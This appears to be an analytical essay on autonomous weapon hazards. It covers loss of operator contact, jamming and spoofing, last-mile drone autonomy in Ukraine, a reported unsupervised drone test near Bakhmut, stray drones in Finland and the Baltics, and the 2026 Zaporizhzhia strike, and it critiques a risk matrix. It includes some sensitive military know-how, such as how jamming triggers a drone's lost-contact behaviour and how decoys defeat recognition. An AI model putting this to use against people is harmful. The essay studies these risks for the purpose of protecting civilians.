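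Outdated information had little to do with this accident. The missile came down a little over two minutes after launch, according to the Central News Agency's *Accidental firing of missile likely due to human error* (2016), and even a 30-knot warship could have moved only about a nautical mile in that time. The missile's range created a different danger, since it can fly 300 kilometres and Taiwan was facing China across the strait. Defense News's source said it never crossed the line halfway between them. If it had hit a Chinese ship, the mistaken launch from a Taiwanese harbour could have started an international crisis.

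These two accidents show that a seeker can find a civilian ship when the crew launching the missile is aiming at another target or at nothing, and that a missile can kill even if it does not explode. They do not show how often such missiles hit the wrong vessel, because uneventful launches attract little attention.

### When more range or time is safer

Long range can also prevent mistakes. A crew 250 nautical miles from an enemy may be beyond the reach of most of its weapons, and so have time to check an uncertain report. From 50 nautical miles, a missile as fast as the Tomahawk would arrive in six minutes, and a 30-knot target could by then be anywhere within an area of only 28 square nautical miles. But at that distance the crew might fire at a doubtful contact for fear of being hit first. Distance can relieve the kind of pressure the Vincennes crew was under when it misidentified an airliner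 while fighting Iranian vessels.

Extra range can raise or lower the risk, depending on how the crew uses it. The risk falls if the crew waits for a second report before launch, and rises if they fire from far away at an hour-old position. Higher speed also lowers the risk, because a missile that flies twice as fast arrives in half the time, and the area where the target might be is then only a quarter as large.

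More time in the air can also reduce wrong attacks if the weapon uses it to search more slowly. Kish assumes that a sensor makes fewer mistakes at lower speed because it gets a longer look at each object. Under his formula, a weapon that recognises 80% of valid targets might attack 7.4% of false targets at full speed and 3.8% at half speed. Over 111 square kilometres with no valid targets and the same density of false ones as before, flying at half speed for twice as long would reduce the chance of a wrong attack from 56% to 35%. The relationship between speed and accuracy is his assumption rather than a measurement. Slower flight also leaves more time for the information used to decide on the launch to go out of date.

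A weapon with almost no range can be as hazardous as one that flies a long way. The searching munition encounters about 11 false targets in the table's 111 square kilometres. A stationary weapon beside a quiet road, where one civilian vehicle passes every ten minutes, would encounter 11 in less than two hours. If it attacks 5% of the civilian vehicles it detects, the chance that it has attacked at least one by then is about 43%, the same as for the munition. If its operator leaves it on overnight, a wrong attack becomes very likely.

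The table compares this imaginary weapon with real designs. The land-attack Tomahawk is not autonomous in the sense used here, because a person chooses its target, but it shows that a weapon can fly far without searching a wide area.

| Weapon | Range | Time active | What it could attack by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-attack Tomahawk | about 1,600 km | two hours or more | Little besides the chosen point, though people may have arrived there since launch |
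| LOCAAS | over 160 km | up to 30 minutes of searching | Anything resembling a target in the area it searches |
| Hsiung Feng III | 300 km | a little over two minutes in the 2016 accident | Any vessel its seeker detects near the end of its flight |
| Imaginary roadside weapon | a few hundred metres | as long as the operator leaves it on | Every vehicle that passes |

Anyone assessing such a weapon should therefore judge range, time and area searched separately. Range determines which people and countries the weapon could reach. Time determines how much the facts may have changed since launch, and area determines how many stationary false targets the weapon will pass. For a weapon that watches one place, the traffic through that place matters more than the area. A rule that limited only range would let the roadside weapon stay on all night, and the missile that hit the fishing boat would have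 been allowed under a limit on flight time alone.

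## Loss of contact with the operator

A weapon on a long mission may lose contact with its operator. Someone who notices a mistake then cannot send a stop command. The time t in the formula for damage potential therefore extends until the weapon runs out of munitions or fuel, unless its own software ends the mission first.

### Why contact fails

Most radio signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth eventually blocks them. If the operator's antenna stands A metres above flat ground and the drone flies at B metres, the greatest distance for direct contact, in kilometres, is about

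4.12 × (√A + √B)

With an antenna 10 metres above the ground, an operator can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 54 kilometres away. If the drone descends to one metre, the range falls to about 17 kilometres, and hills and buildings can reduce it further. A drone that descends to attack may therefore lose contact when its operator most needs to see the target.

A satellite can relay signals over the horizon, but this adds delay and expense. Many communications satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometres. At that height, a picture from the drone takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and the operator's command takes as long to go back. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers about 24 metres during the round trip. Satellites in low orbits shorten the delay, but an army may depend on a company that can withdraw the service. SpaceX cut off Russian troops'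 unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so the signal from a jammer one kilometre from a drone can be 100 times as strong there as the signal from an equally powerful transmitter ten kilometres away. Jamming can also block the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position, and "spoofing" replaces them with false ones.

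Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a few metres. Very low frequencies go deeper but carry little data. Sound travels much farther under water, but at only about 1.5 kilometres a second, so a stop command from 15 kilometres away would take ten seconds to arrive.

Some weapons are used without a link to their operator because a transmission can reveal where the weapon or the operator is. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 sent no radio signals.

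### What the weapon does next

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact. Each choice has its own hazard.

| Behaviour after losing contact | Main hazard |
|---|---|
| Return to the launch site | It carries a live warhead back towards its own troops, and may go the wrong way if it has also lost its position |
| Land | It leaves explosives for whoever finds it |
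| Self-destruct | It explodes wherever it happens to be, or fails to explode and falls |
| Continue to a fixed point | It acts on old information, and perhaps on a false position |
| Select a target | It may attack something no person has looked at |

None of these responses is safest everywhere. Self-destruction is nearly harmless over open sea, but over a city it could kill more people than continuing to an isolated ammunition depot. Continuing to a fixed point confines the attack to a place that a person chose, if the navigation works. Letting the weapon select a target removes that restriction and adds the risk of the classification and judgement errors described in earlier sections.

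An enemy can also use jamming to trigger whatever a drone is designed to do when it loses contact. If the drone self-destructs, jamming is enough to defeat it. If it starts selecting targets itself, jamming takes the human out of the loop. An army might approve this second kind of drone as a weapon with a human in the loop, but how often it attacked without one would depend on enemy jamming.

### From jamming to on-board guidance in Ukraine

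The Russian and Ukrainian armies jam radio so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, Hindustan Times reports. Both sides responded by adding onboard software that steers the drone through the final seconds even if jamming cuts the link. Soldiers call this "last-mile autonomy". An operator still finds and designates the target. Both armies have flown drones with machine vision for about two years.

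A drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person chose its target. But once contact is lost, nobody can call off the attack the way the American crew over Kosovo did, three seconds before their weapon would have hit a church. If the drone locks on from 500 metres away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it reaches the target 18 seconds later. In that time, a bus could drive up beside the target, or the software could switch to a similar vehicle after the target passes behind a tree.

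In August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said it aimed to equip all its front-line drones with such systems, according to UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*. A month later, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the ministry claimed that successful strikes using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting number. It also left out failed and mistaken attacks, so the rise could come entirely from using AI guidance more often, without any improvement in accuracy.

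The ministry also described a test of seven companies' drones. Each had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A company passed if its drone hit the vehicle twice in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

Three attempts cannot establish high reliability. A drone that hits 70% of the time would pass such a test 78% of the time. The ministry's description mentions no civilian vehicles or decoys, so the test measured whether the drones could hit a vehicle but gave them no chance to hit the wrong one. The ministry says that a human still decides whether to strike. РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), a Russian-language report on the same test, adds that military units will decide when to use the function on particular missions.

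The next step is to let the drone find the target too. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Teslova (2026) quotes a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes. He says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough target area over 160 kilometres away and use AI to direct them on to military targets as they find them. The Hornet is an autonomous weapon if it attacks without a person's approval, but his description leaves open whether it does.

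Last-stage guidance is designed to finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to the operator, but jamming is only part of the reason to let a drone select its own targets. An operator who wants to hit moving lorries 160 kilometres away may not know where they are at launch, so on-board selection would be useful even without jamming. On-board selection also hides the operator and lets a few people launch many drones.

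Militaries can also counter jamming without autonomy. Russia has widely used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, and has linked drones into networks that relay one another's signals. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says Russian developers have reportedly used fibre-optic drones as relays to extend the range of other drones to as much as 60 kilometres. These methods keep the operator in contact with the drone, although a cable can snag and a relay can fail.

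### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told reporters about a test in which drones had apparently killed people without any contact with an operator. The test took place about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. He spoke at an event organised by a Ukrainian embassy, according to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, which summarises an article in New Scientist.

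By Kokhanovskyy's account, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then searched a set area in "Terminator" mode, attacking whatever their recognition software found. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". By his account the lack of contact was planned, although some later reports describe the drones as cut off from their link, which sounds like the result of jamming.

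Kokhanovskyy was not at the test. Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian unit ran it and later sent piloted drones to examine the area. Kokhanovskyy said the ten drones had hit several soldiers and a lorry. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports at least two dead combatants, and Small Wars Journal mentions two Russian soldiers. Главком reports that no video of the attack exists.

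The public evidence is therefore one man's second-hand account. Pictures taken afterwards could show bodies and a wrecked lorry, but in an area of heavy fighting they might not show which weapon had caused the deaths. They would also show little about what the software had recognised, or whether the drones had attacked anything else. Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the subject. Small Wars Journal, which qualifies the claim with "if true", says he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones.

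The claim is still plausible. A drone would only have to fly a few kilometres and attack an object its classifier identifies as a target, and simpler weapons have attacked radars this way for decades. If the account is accurate, the test was hazardous regardless of what the drones hit, because nobody could have stopped an attack on a medic or a man trying to surrender. The operators relied entirely on their belief that everyone in the area was a legitimate target.

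Kokhanovskyy said the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack kept Ukraine from adopting the method widely. He said officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban. A Ukrainian drone officer who had no part in the test told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop.

When a jammed drone operates behind enemy lines, the army that launched it may never learn of a mistake, because it will rarely be able to recover the wreckage. Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further, arguing that nobody can verify what such drones saw or attacked, even afterwards. That claim is too sweeping, since investigators read the software in drones they recovered at Zaporizhzhia.

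### Drones that crossed the wrong border

A weapon out of contact with its operator can be dangerous even if it never selects a target. In 2025 and 2026, drones on long flights towards Russia flew over or came down in countries that were not at war.

Four Ukrainian drones came down in Finland in March and April 2026. Police and border guards concluded in September that nobody had aimed them at Finland, and that strong jamming of satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather, had pushed them off course (Reuters, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). Finland's communications agency, Traficom, had separately recorded more such interference that spring (*Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland*, 2026).

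A drone without satellite navigation may be unable to measure accurately how far the wind has pushed it off course. A steady crosswind of 36 kilometres an hour will carry a drone 36 kilometres sideways in an hour if it does not correct its course. An operator with a working link and a camera might notice an unfamiliar coastline and realise that the drone is off course.

Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that all four drones carried explosives but only one exploded when it fell. Police used a controlled detonation to destroy the warhead of one drone found near Kouvola, DW reported. Nobody was hurt. Unexploded warheads like these are a hazard of any weapon that simply comes down when its mission fails.

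The evidence from the Baltic states is less settled. On 25 March a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking that night. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that the head of Estonia's security service confirmed at the time that the drone was Ukrainian. But when prosecutors closed the case in October, they said they could not reliably determine the drone's origin from the surviving parts or establish exactly what had happened. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that prosecutors found no grounds to think it was a deliberate attack on Estonia.

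Drones also crashed in Lithuania on 23 March and in Latvia on 25 March. Russian electronic warfare probably caused both crashes, according to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026) by OSW, a Polish research institute. On 7 May a Ukrainian drone hit an empty oil tank at Rēzekne in Latvia, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). On 19 May a Romanian fighter shot down a drone over Estonia. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) says the drone was probably Ukrainian and that Russia was jamming and spoofing heavily at the time. Estonia's security service had given a similar preliminary explanation for a drone that crashed there in August 2025, according to The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range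 War* (2025).

Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had deliberately diverted the drones that entered Latvia in May. Russia could do this by spoofing, but its efforts to protect its ports might also send drones off course unintentionally. Military Times said in March that it was unclear which was happening. The Finnish investigation blamed jamming, which blocks signals but doesn't steer a drone.

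A small error in direction takes a drone further off course the farther it flies. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory. Over that distance, a constant error of three degrees puts a drone about 52 kilometres off course, more than the distance from Ust-Luga to Auvere. Few drones strayed compared with the hundreds that Ukraine had launched towards north-western Russia, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. But even a few stray drones can cause serious trouble, as when the strike on the empty oil tank led to a top-level resignation in Latvia (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*).

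More autonomy could have made these flights safer or more dangerous, depending on the kind. The defence ministry says some Ukrainian drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground with stored maps, which should make them less likely to stray. But autonomous target selection could make a stray drone more dangerous, because a classifier trained to recognise Russian oil tanks would probably recognise Latvian ones just as readily.

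### Timers, boundaries and the pressure to finish the mission

A common reply is that a weapon can carry safeguards that work without a link to the operator. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, recommends limiting the time and area of operation, including deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms, keeping civilians out of the area, and letting users supervise and intervene. When contact fails, users can no longer intervene, so the other measures have to be strict enough on their own.

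A timer is simple, and jamming need not affect it if the weapon has its own clock. But the time limit has to allow for headwinds and detours. If a drone on a 1,000-kilometre mission gets 10% more time than it should need, it can fly another 100 kilometres before the timer ends the flight, twice the distance from Ust-Luga to Auvere. Timers work much better on short missions. A quadcopter that takes ten minutes to fly five kilometres can cover only another 2.5 kilometres if it gets five extra minutes.

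A geographic boundary works only if the weapon calculates its position correctly. If spoofing makes a drone over Estonia calculate that it is over Russia, its software will not detect that it has crossed the boundary. Designers can reduce this risk by comparing satellite signals with an independent source, such as a map of the terrain, and ending the mission when the two disagree. Disarming the warhead first would make the drone's descent safer, but the impact alone can still kill, as it did when a missile struck a Taiwanese fishing captain's boat in 2016 and killed him without exploding.

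The military objection is that such safeguards waste weapons. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts off 60 of them. Half of the 40 still in contact hit valid targets. If the other 60 search for targets by themselves, each has a 30% chance of hitting a valid one and a 5% chance of attacking an invalid one.

| | Drones launched | Valid targets hit | Wrong engagements by drones out of contact |
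|---|---|---|---|
| Drones out of contact self-destruct | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Drones out of contact select targets | 100 | 38 | 3 |
| Drones out of contact self-destruct, and the army launches more | 190 | 38 | 0 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the army needs 90 more drones to hit as many targets without letting drones select them. Along the way, 114 drones will also self-destruct, which is a small danger over empty fields but a larger one over villages.

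Cost is another reason armies are reluctant to let a drone abandon an attack when its link fails. A Ukrainian company quoted by Hindustan Times says that a drone fitted with its guidance module costs 10% to 20% more but hits its target two to five times as often. If so, each hit costs 40% to 78% less. These figures come from the seller and concern guidance to a target that an operator has already chosen.

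The unit that launches the drones knows about every one it loses to a self-destruct timer, but it may never learn of the three wrong engagements, because those drones were out of contact. An army that judges its settings by reported results will therefore tend to loosen them, even if nobody intends to accept more civilian deaths.

Last-stage guidance offers a compromise in which a drone that loses contact would finish its attack only if an operator had already designated the target, and would otherwise end its mission. If 40 of the 60 drones in the example lost contact after an operator had designated their targets, the army would give up only the other 20. Nobody could call off the 40 attacks, but a person would have looked at each target beforehand.

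## How the drivers act together

The effect of each hazard driver depends on the others, so an assessor who considers them separately can badly misjudge how hazardous a weapon is. For example, losing contact with a drone does far less harm if it has one small missile left than if it has forty large ones.

### Adding, compounding and cascading

Blanchard and colleagues take three kinds of interaction from the climate framework. Drivers aggregate when each contributes independently to the total risk. They compound when one makes another worse or when two make each other worse. They cascade when one driver sets off others in a chain reaction.

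The simplest way the drivers act together is aggregation, in which separate risks add up. Suppose that a drone has a 2% chance per mission of mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle and attacking it. For unrelated reasons, it also has a 1% chance of drifting off course and attacking something in the wrong town. The chance of at least one of these errors is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.98%, which is almost exactly the sum. Navigation good enough to prevent the second error would still leave the 2% risk of the first.

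*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* names two weaknesses that could compound: brittleness in unfamiliar conditions and output that an operator cannot understand. Suppose 1 in 100 of a weapon's target labels is wrong in familiar conditions and 10 in 100 are wrong in snow. Suppose also that a supervisor who can see the reason for a label stops 80% of the wrong attacks, while one who cannot stops only 20%.

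| Wrong attacks per 100 labels | Supervisor can see the reason | Supervisor cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Snow | 2 | 8 |

Snow alone adds 1.8 wrong attacks and opacity alone adds 0.6, but together they add 7.8. The influence between compounding drivers can run one way or both ways. For example, a long flight gives a self-updating model more time to change for the worse, but the change does not lengthen the flight. In contrast, a crew that trusts its weapon may let it fire faster, which then forces the crew to rely on it more.

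In a cascade, the first event causes the later ones. For example, jamming cuts a drone's link, the drone switches to selecting its own targets, and its classifier then labels vehicles without a person checking the labels. In the previous section's invented example, the jammed drones made three wrong engagements if they selected targets and none if they destroyed themselves. Changing what the drones did after losing their link was enough to break the chain, whereas independent faults each need a separate repair.

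### A worked example

The formula for damage potential, the harm that a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it or it stops, was D = min(M, r × t) × h. Suppose that a drone carries four missiles, attacks once a minute, and starts to fail over an area with 1,000 people per square kilometre. A supervisor can stop it after two minutes. Each missile harms everyone within 10 metres, so h is about 0.314 people per attack, and

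D = min(4, 1 × 2) × 0.314 ≈ 0.63

The table shows what happens if the supervisor loses contact for 30 minutes, if the missiles have a radius of 50 metres, and if both are true.

| | Attacks before it stops | People harmed per attack | D | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after 2 minutes, 10 m radius | 2 | 0.314 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Contact lost for 30 minutes, 10 m radius | 4 | 0.314 | 1.26 | 2 times |
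| Stopped after 2 minutes, 50 m radius | 2 | 7.85 | 15.7 | 25 times |
| Contact lost for 30 minutes, 50 m radius | 4 | 7.85 | 31.4 | 50 times |

Calculating the two increases separately and adding them to the original figure gives about 16 people harmed. The correct figure is 31, so nearly half of the harm occurs only because the two changes are combined.

Making the delay 15 times as long only doubles D, because the drone fires its last missile after four minutes. The other 26 minutes add nothing to D, although the drone could still crash into someone.

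If the drone carried 40 missiles instead of four and the supervisor could still stop it after two minutes, it would have time for only two attacks, and D would remain 0.63. The larger load would therefore appear harmless if tested by itself. But if the supervisor also lost contact for half an hour, the drone would make 30 attacks and D would be 9.4, which is 15 times the original figure. With four missiles, losing contact only doubled D.

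These multiples depend on where people are. The factor of 25 for the larger warhead assumes that they are spread evenly over the ground. If every missile hit a bus with 40 passengers, as in the earlier payload example, the larger warhead would raise h by only 19%. The larger warhead and the lost contact together would then multiply D by about 2.4 instead of 50, though D itself would be much larger, at 192 people.

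D also leaves out p, the probability of failure. If an untested update doubled p for the drone in the last row of the table, its expected harm per mission, p × D, would be 100 times that of the drone in the first row.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing type, and it arrived in a group of about six. The fullest account is a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, which drew on Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

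According to Hindustan Times, operators launched the drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line without designating a specific object to hit. The software was supposed to choose one, most likely the station's propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that one drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed a 19-year-old accounting student and two men aged 41 and 48.

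The first official account was slightly different. On the day of the attack, Главком quoted the regional governor as saying that the drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there. By then two people had died and nine were injured, including an eight-year-old boy. Both accounts could be true if the wall was close enough to the station for the blast to reach the cars. The governor could also have described an explosion beside the station this way before anyone had reconstructed the drone's flight.

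Several pieces of evidence suggest no person chose the final target. Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio signals from the group, and the drones had cameras but no antennas to reach an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish newspaper report, points out that a missing antenna does not prove autonomous targeting, because a drone can fly a pre-set route. The Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside the drones do not prove it either, because a drone with last-mile autonomy, whose operator designates the target, can carry the same computer.

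The software is better evidence that the drone could select its own target. Ukrainian officials said that the drone's minicomputer was not encrypted, so specialists could see the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified which kinds of object it would attack. The drone could recognise propane tanks but could not receive an operator's choice of target, so that ability had little use except to let the drone select a tank itself.

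Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but they do not show what code was on it, and the description of the code comes from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, though in Rzeczpospolita's version she said this would be so if the findings were confirmed.

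The drone's actions in its last seconds are even less certain. The code could show what the drone was able to attack, but not whether it had recognised a propane tank before it hit the wall. It may still have been navigating towards the station, in which case it never selected a target.

The table assigns each step to a driver.

| Step | Driver or other factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operators sent the drone to a petrol station in a city | A human decision that determined exposure | Ukrainian investigators' conclusion |
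| It flew with no link | Range and duration, with no means of correction | No antennas on the drones and no radio signals, according to Ukrainian officials |
| A fixed model was to choose an object at the station | Autonomy in the critical functions, and target recognition | Officials' reading of the code; the choice of a tank that day is an inference |
| It struck a wall on the approach | Autonomy in flight, which is not a critical function | Reported from the investigation; the cause is unclear |
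| The warhead exploded beside people | Payload and exposure | Three deaths; the reports do not give the size of the warhead |

The table does not include learning after deployment. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the newspaper that the system was a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track particular objects, which fits a fixed model. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, expects the Russians to look for errors and correct them, which would be retraining between missions. The lack of a communications link could slow this down, because the drone sends its developers no pictures of what went wrong.

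### What went wrong

The reported failure was in flying, not in recognising a target. A drone with a perfect classifier could have hit the same wall, and so could a drone with no classifier flying the same path to fixed coordinates. On-board target selection may still have contributed, for instance if the drone recognised a tank and dived towards it without allowing for the building in between. The published accounts do not establish whether this happened.

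The lack of a link to a pilot is more clearly connected to the deaths. A pilot watching through the camera might have seen the building and steered around it or aimed for empty ground. But pilots crash drones too, and jamming might have cut the link when the pilot needed it.

Better software might have led to more deaths. If the drone had recognised the propane tanks and hit them, burning gas might have killed people at the station, and developers could still have recorded a success. Much of the danger came from people's decision to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

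The case also shows that the formula can miss deaths from crashes. The drone had one warhead, so M was 1 and no delay could have produced a second attack. p counts only wrong engagements, and a crash on the way to the intended target is arguably not an attack, so a safety assessment based on p could leave out these three deaths. To include them, it would need a separate probability for crashes, multiplied by the harm the warhead does wherever the drone comes down.

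Records of the strike can hide this. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes the drone as having "independently selected and struck a gas station". A researcher using such entries to count accidents by cause would probably attribute the deaths to target selection. Judging by this case, the count would then overstate the danger of classifiers and understate the danger of flight control.

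The defences in Zaporizhzhia could also produce a cascade. Tom's Hardware reports that people there have propped plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. If the sheeting works, the tanks are safer, but the drone will still come down somewhere with a live warhead and no operator to direct it.

### The risk matrix

Blanchard and colleagues turn such an analysis into a rating with a risk matrix, a grid that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. The matrix in their manuscript, adapted from earlier work, has five levels of severity and four ratings.

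| Severity | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The manuscript labels the likelihood axis with a per cent sign, but its text defines likelihood on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The numbers must therefore be probabilities, and the first column covers likelihoods up to one in five. If they were percentages, the scale would end at 1% and could not include a weapon that fails one time in ten.

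The ratings work poorly for rare catastrophes if they are read as probabilities. A weapon with a one-in-six chance (about 0.17) of doing serious harm would count as a negligible risk. An autonomous nuclear weapon with a one-in-ten chance of destroying a city by mistake would count as low, while a weapon with a 70% chance of light harm would count as high. If "major" harm meant 1,000 deaths and "light" harm meant one, a 10% chance of major harm would mean 100 expected deaths, while a 70% chance of light harm would mean 0.7 but get the worse rating.

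A weapon can reach the first column on very little evidence. Fourteen independent trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that its chance of failure is below 0.20. Hundreds or thousands more trials might show that the weapon is far safer, but they could not improve its rating, because the matrix has no column for a lower chance of failure.

The ratings also depend on the period they cover, which the matrix does not specify. Suppose a weapon has a 5% chance of doing major harm on each mission. The risk is low for one mission, but over 20 missions the chance of major harm at least once is 64%, and the risk is extreme. A regulator that rated missions one at a time could approve all 20 even though the risk of the whole campaign was far above what it would accept.

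A small change in an estimate can also change the rating too much. When the likelihood of serious harm rises past 0.20, the rating jumps from negligible to high, skipping low. Few estimates for autonomous weapons are precise enough to distinguish 0.19 from 0.21.

Blanchard and colleagues offer the matrix as an initial framework rather than a conclusive method, and acknowledge that others have criticised such matrices. They suggest refinements such as overlapping categories and continuous scales with uncertainty bands. They also warn that likelihood and severity are partly subjective, so two regulators, or the same regulator at different times, could rate the same deployment differently. Under their approach, whether a weapon is acceptable depends on both the rating and the community's willingness to take risks.

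These caveats are fair, but the problem with rare catastrophes comes from where this particular matrix sets its category boundaries, and it would be easy to reduce. If each column covered a factor of ten in probability, the matrix could separate a chance of 1 in 10 from 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Its designers would also have to define the severity levels in numbers and add at least one above "major", so that the loss of a city would be rated more severe than the loss of a bus.

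### Correcting for weak knowledge

Blanchard and colleagues' manuscript includes one helpful correction, based on the work of the risk researcher Terje Aven. They propose grading the knowledge behind each probability as strong, medium or weak, and adjusting the probability accordingly. An assessor would consider how much relevant data there is, whether the assumptions are sound, how well people understand the system and whether experts agree. The data could come from simulations, field trials and actual use.

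In their example, an assessor puts the chance of erroneous targeting in the lowest band, but on weak knowledge. The risk could then equal that of an adversarial attack placed one band higher on strong knowledge. In the matrix, moving one column to the right raises the risk rating for serious harm from negligible to high, and for major harm from low to high.

Knowledge about how autonomous weapons behave in combat is usually weak, so this would fix many of the worst ratings. It also gives a sensible way to treat learning, since the assessor can downgrade the knowledge from strong to weak after an update and raise the rating until somebody has tested the new version.

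The correction has no effect when the knowledge is strong. If a weapon's makers had shown in thousands of realistic trials that it did serious harm on 15% of missions, the weapon would keep its negligible rating. The manuscript also does not specify exactly how far to move a probability when the knowledge is weak, so two assessors could still disagree.

### Why nobody has weighed the drivers

The framework's main advantage over a list of drivers is that it directs an assessor to how the drivers combine. A list would show that the drone with 40 missiles had a large payload and a vulnerable link. An assessor would have to consider the two together to see that the payload was harmless while the link worked but very dangerous once it failed. The framework also includes people's circumstances and the measures that protect them, which a list of the weapon's own properties would leave out.

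Decisions made away from the battlefield can add to the risks too. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish extrinsic risks, which come from outside the weapon, from ancillary risks, which come from regulation. Political pressure, for example, is an extrinsic risk that could hurry a weapon into service before anyone has tested it in all the likely conditions. This would compound the weapon's own faults, because fewer tests would leave more of them undiscovered. Rules that were too strict could create an ancillary risk by preventing the use of a weapon that would have harmed fewer civilians.

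However, the framework has no rule for calculating the effect of a combination, and its categories overlap. For example, jamming that makes a drone select its own targets is a cascade, but the lost link then compounds with the payload. Two assessors could label the same events differently and still agree on the harm. The labels help assessors find interactions, but calculating the effects requires a separate model, such as the formula for D.

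There appears to be no published estimate of how much each driver contributes to the total risk. One reason is that a driver's contribution varies from case to case. In the worked example, losing contact for half an hour multiplied D by 2 with four missiles and by 15 with forty. With one missile, it would not have changed D. Any estimate for loss of contact would therefore need to include the payload, the rate of fire and the place.

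Combat records are a poor basis for such estimates because the drivers tend to occur together. The Zaporizhzhia drone flew beyond the front, had no communications link and could apparently select its own target, and one crash cannot show how much each of these added. Researchers would need data on many attacks by weapons that differed in only one respect, including attacks in which nothing went wrong. Armies keep most of that information secret, and may not have it for weapons that send no data back.

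Values complicate matters further. Blanchard and colleagues observe that the weight someone gives a driver partly reflects how they perceive risk. To judge whether a risk is tolerable, they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × A) / (C × B)

Here I is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and C is how important the competing military interest is in the particular case. A is the general importance of the principle, and B is the general importance of the interest. If A and B are equal, I is 4 and C is 2, then W is 2, which favours protecting the principle. Blanchard and colleagues do not assign real values to the principles, because there is no consensus on the risks of autonomous weapons and any numbers could seem arbitrary.

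That is a good reason to leave A and B to political debate, but researchers could measure the drivers' physical effects in trials. Four drivers with two settings each (say, approval or no approval, a fixed or an updated model, a small or a large payload, and a short or a long mission) give 16 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take 4,800 trials, and even a combination with no failures could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%.

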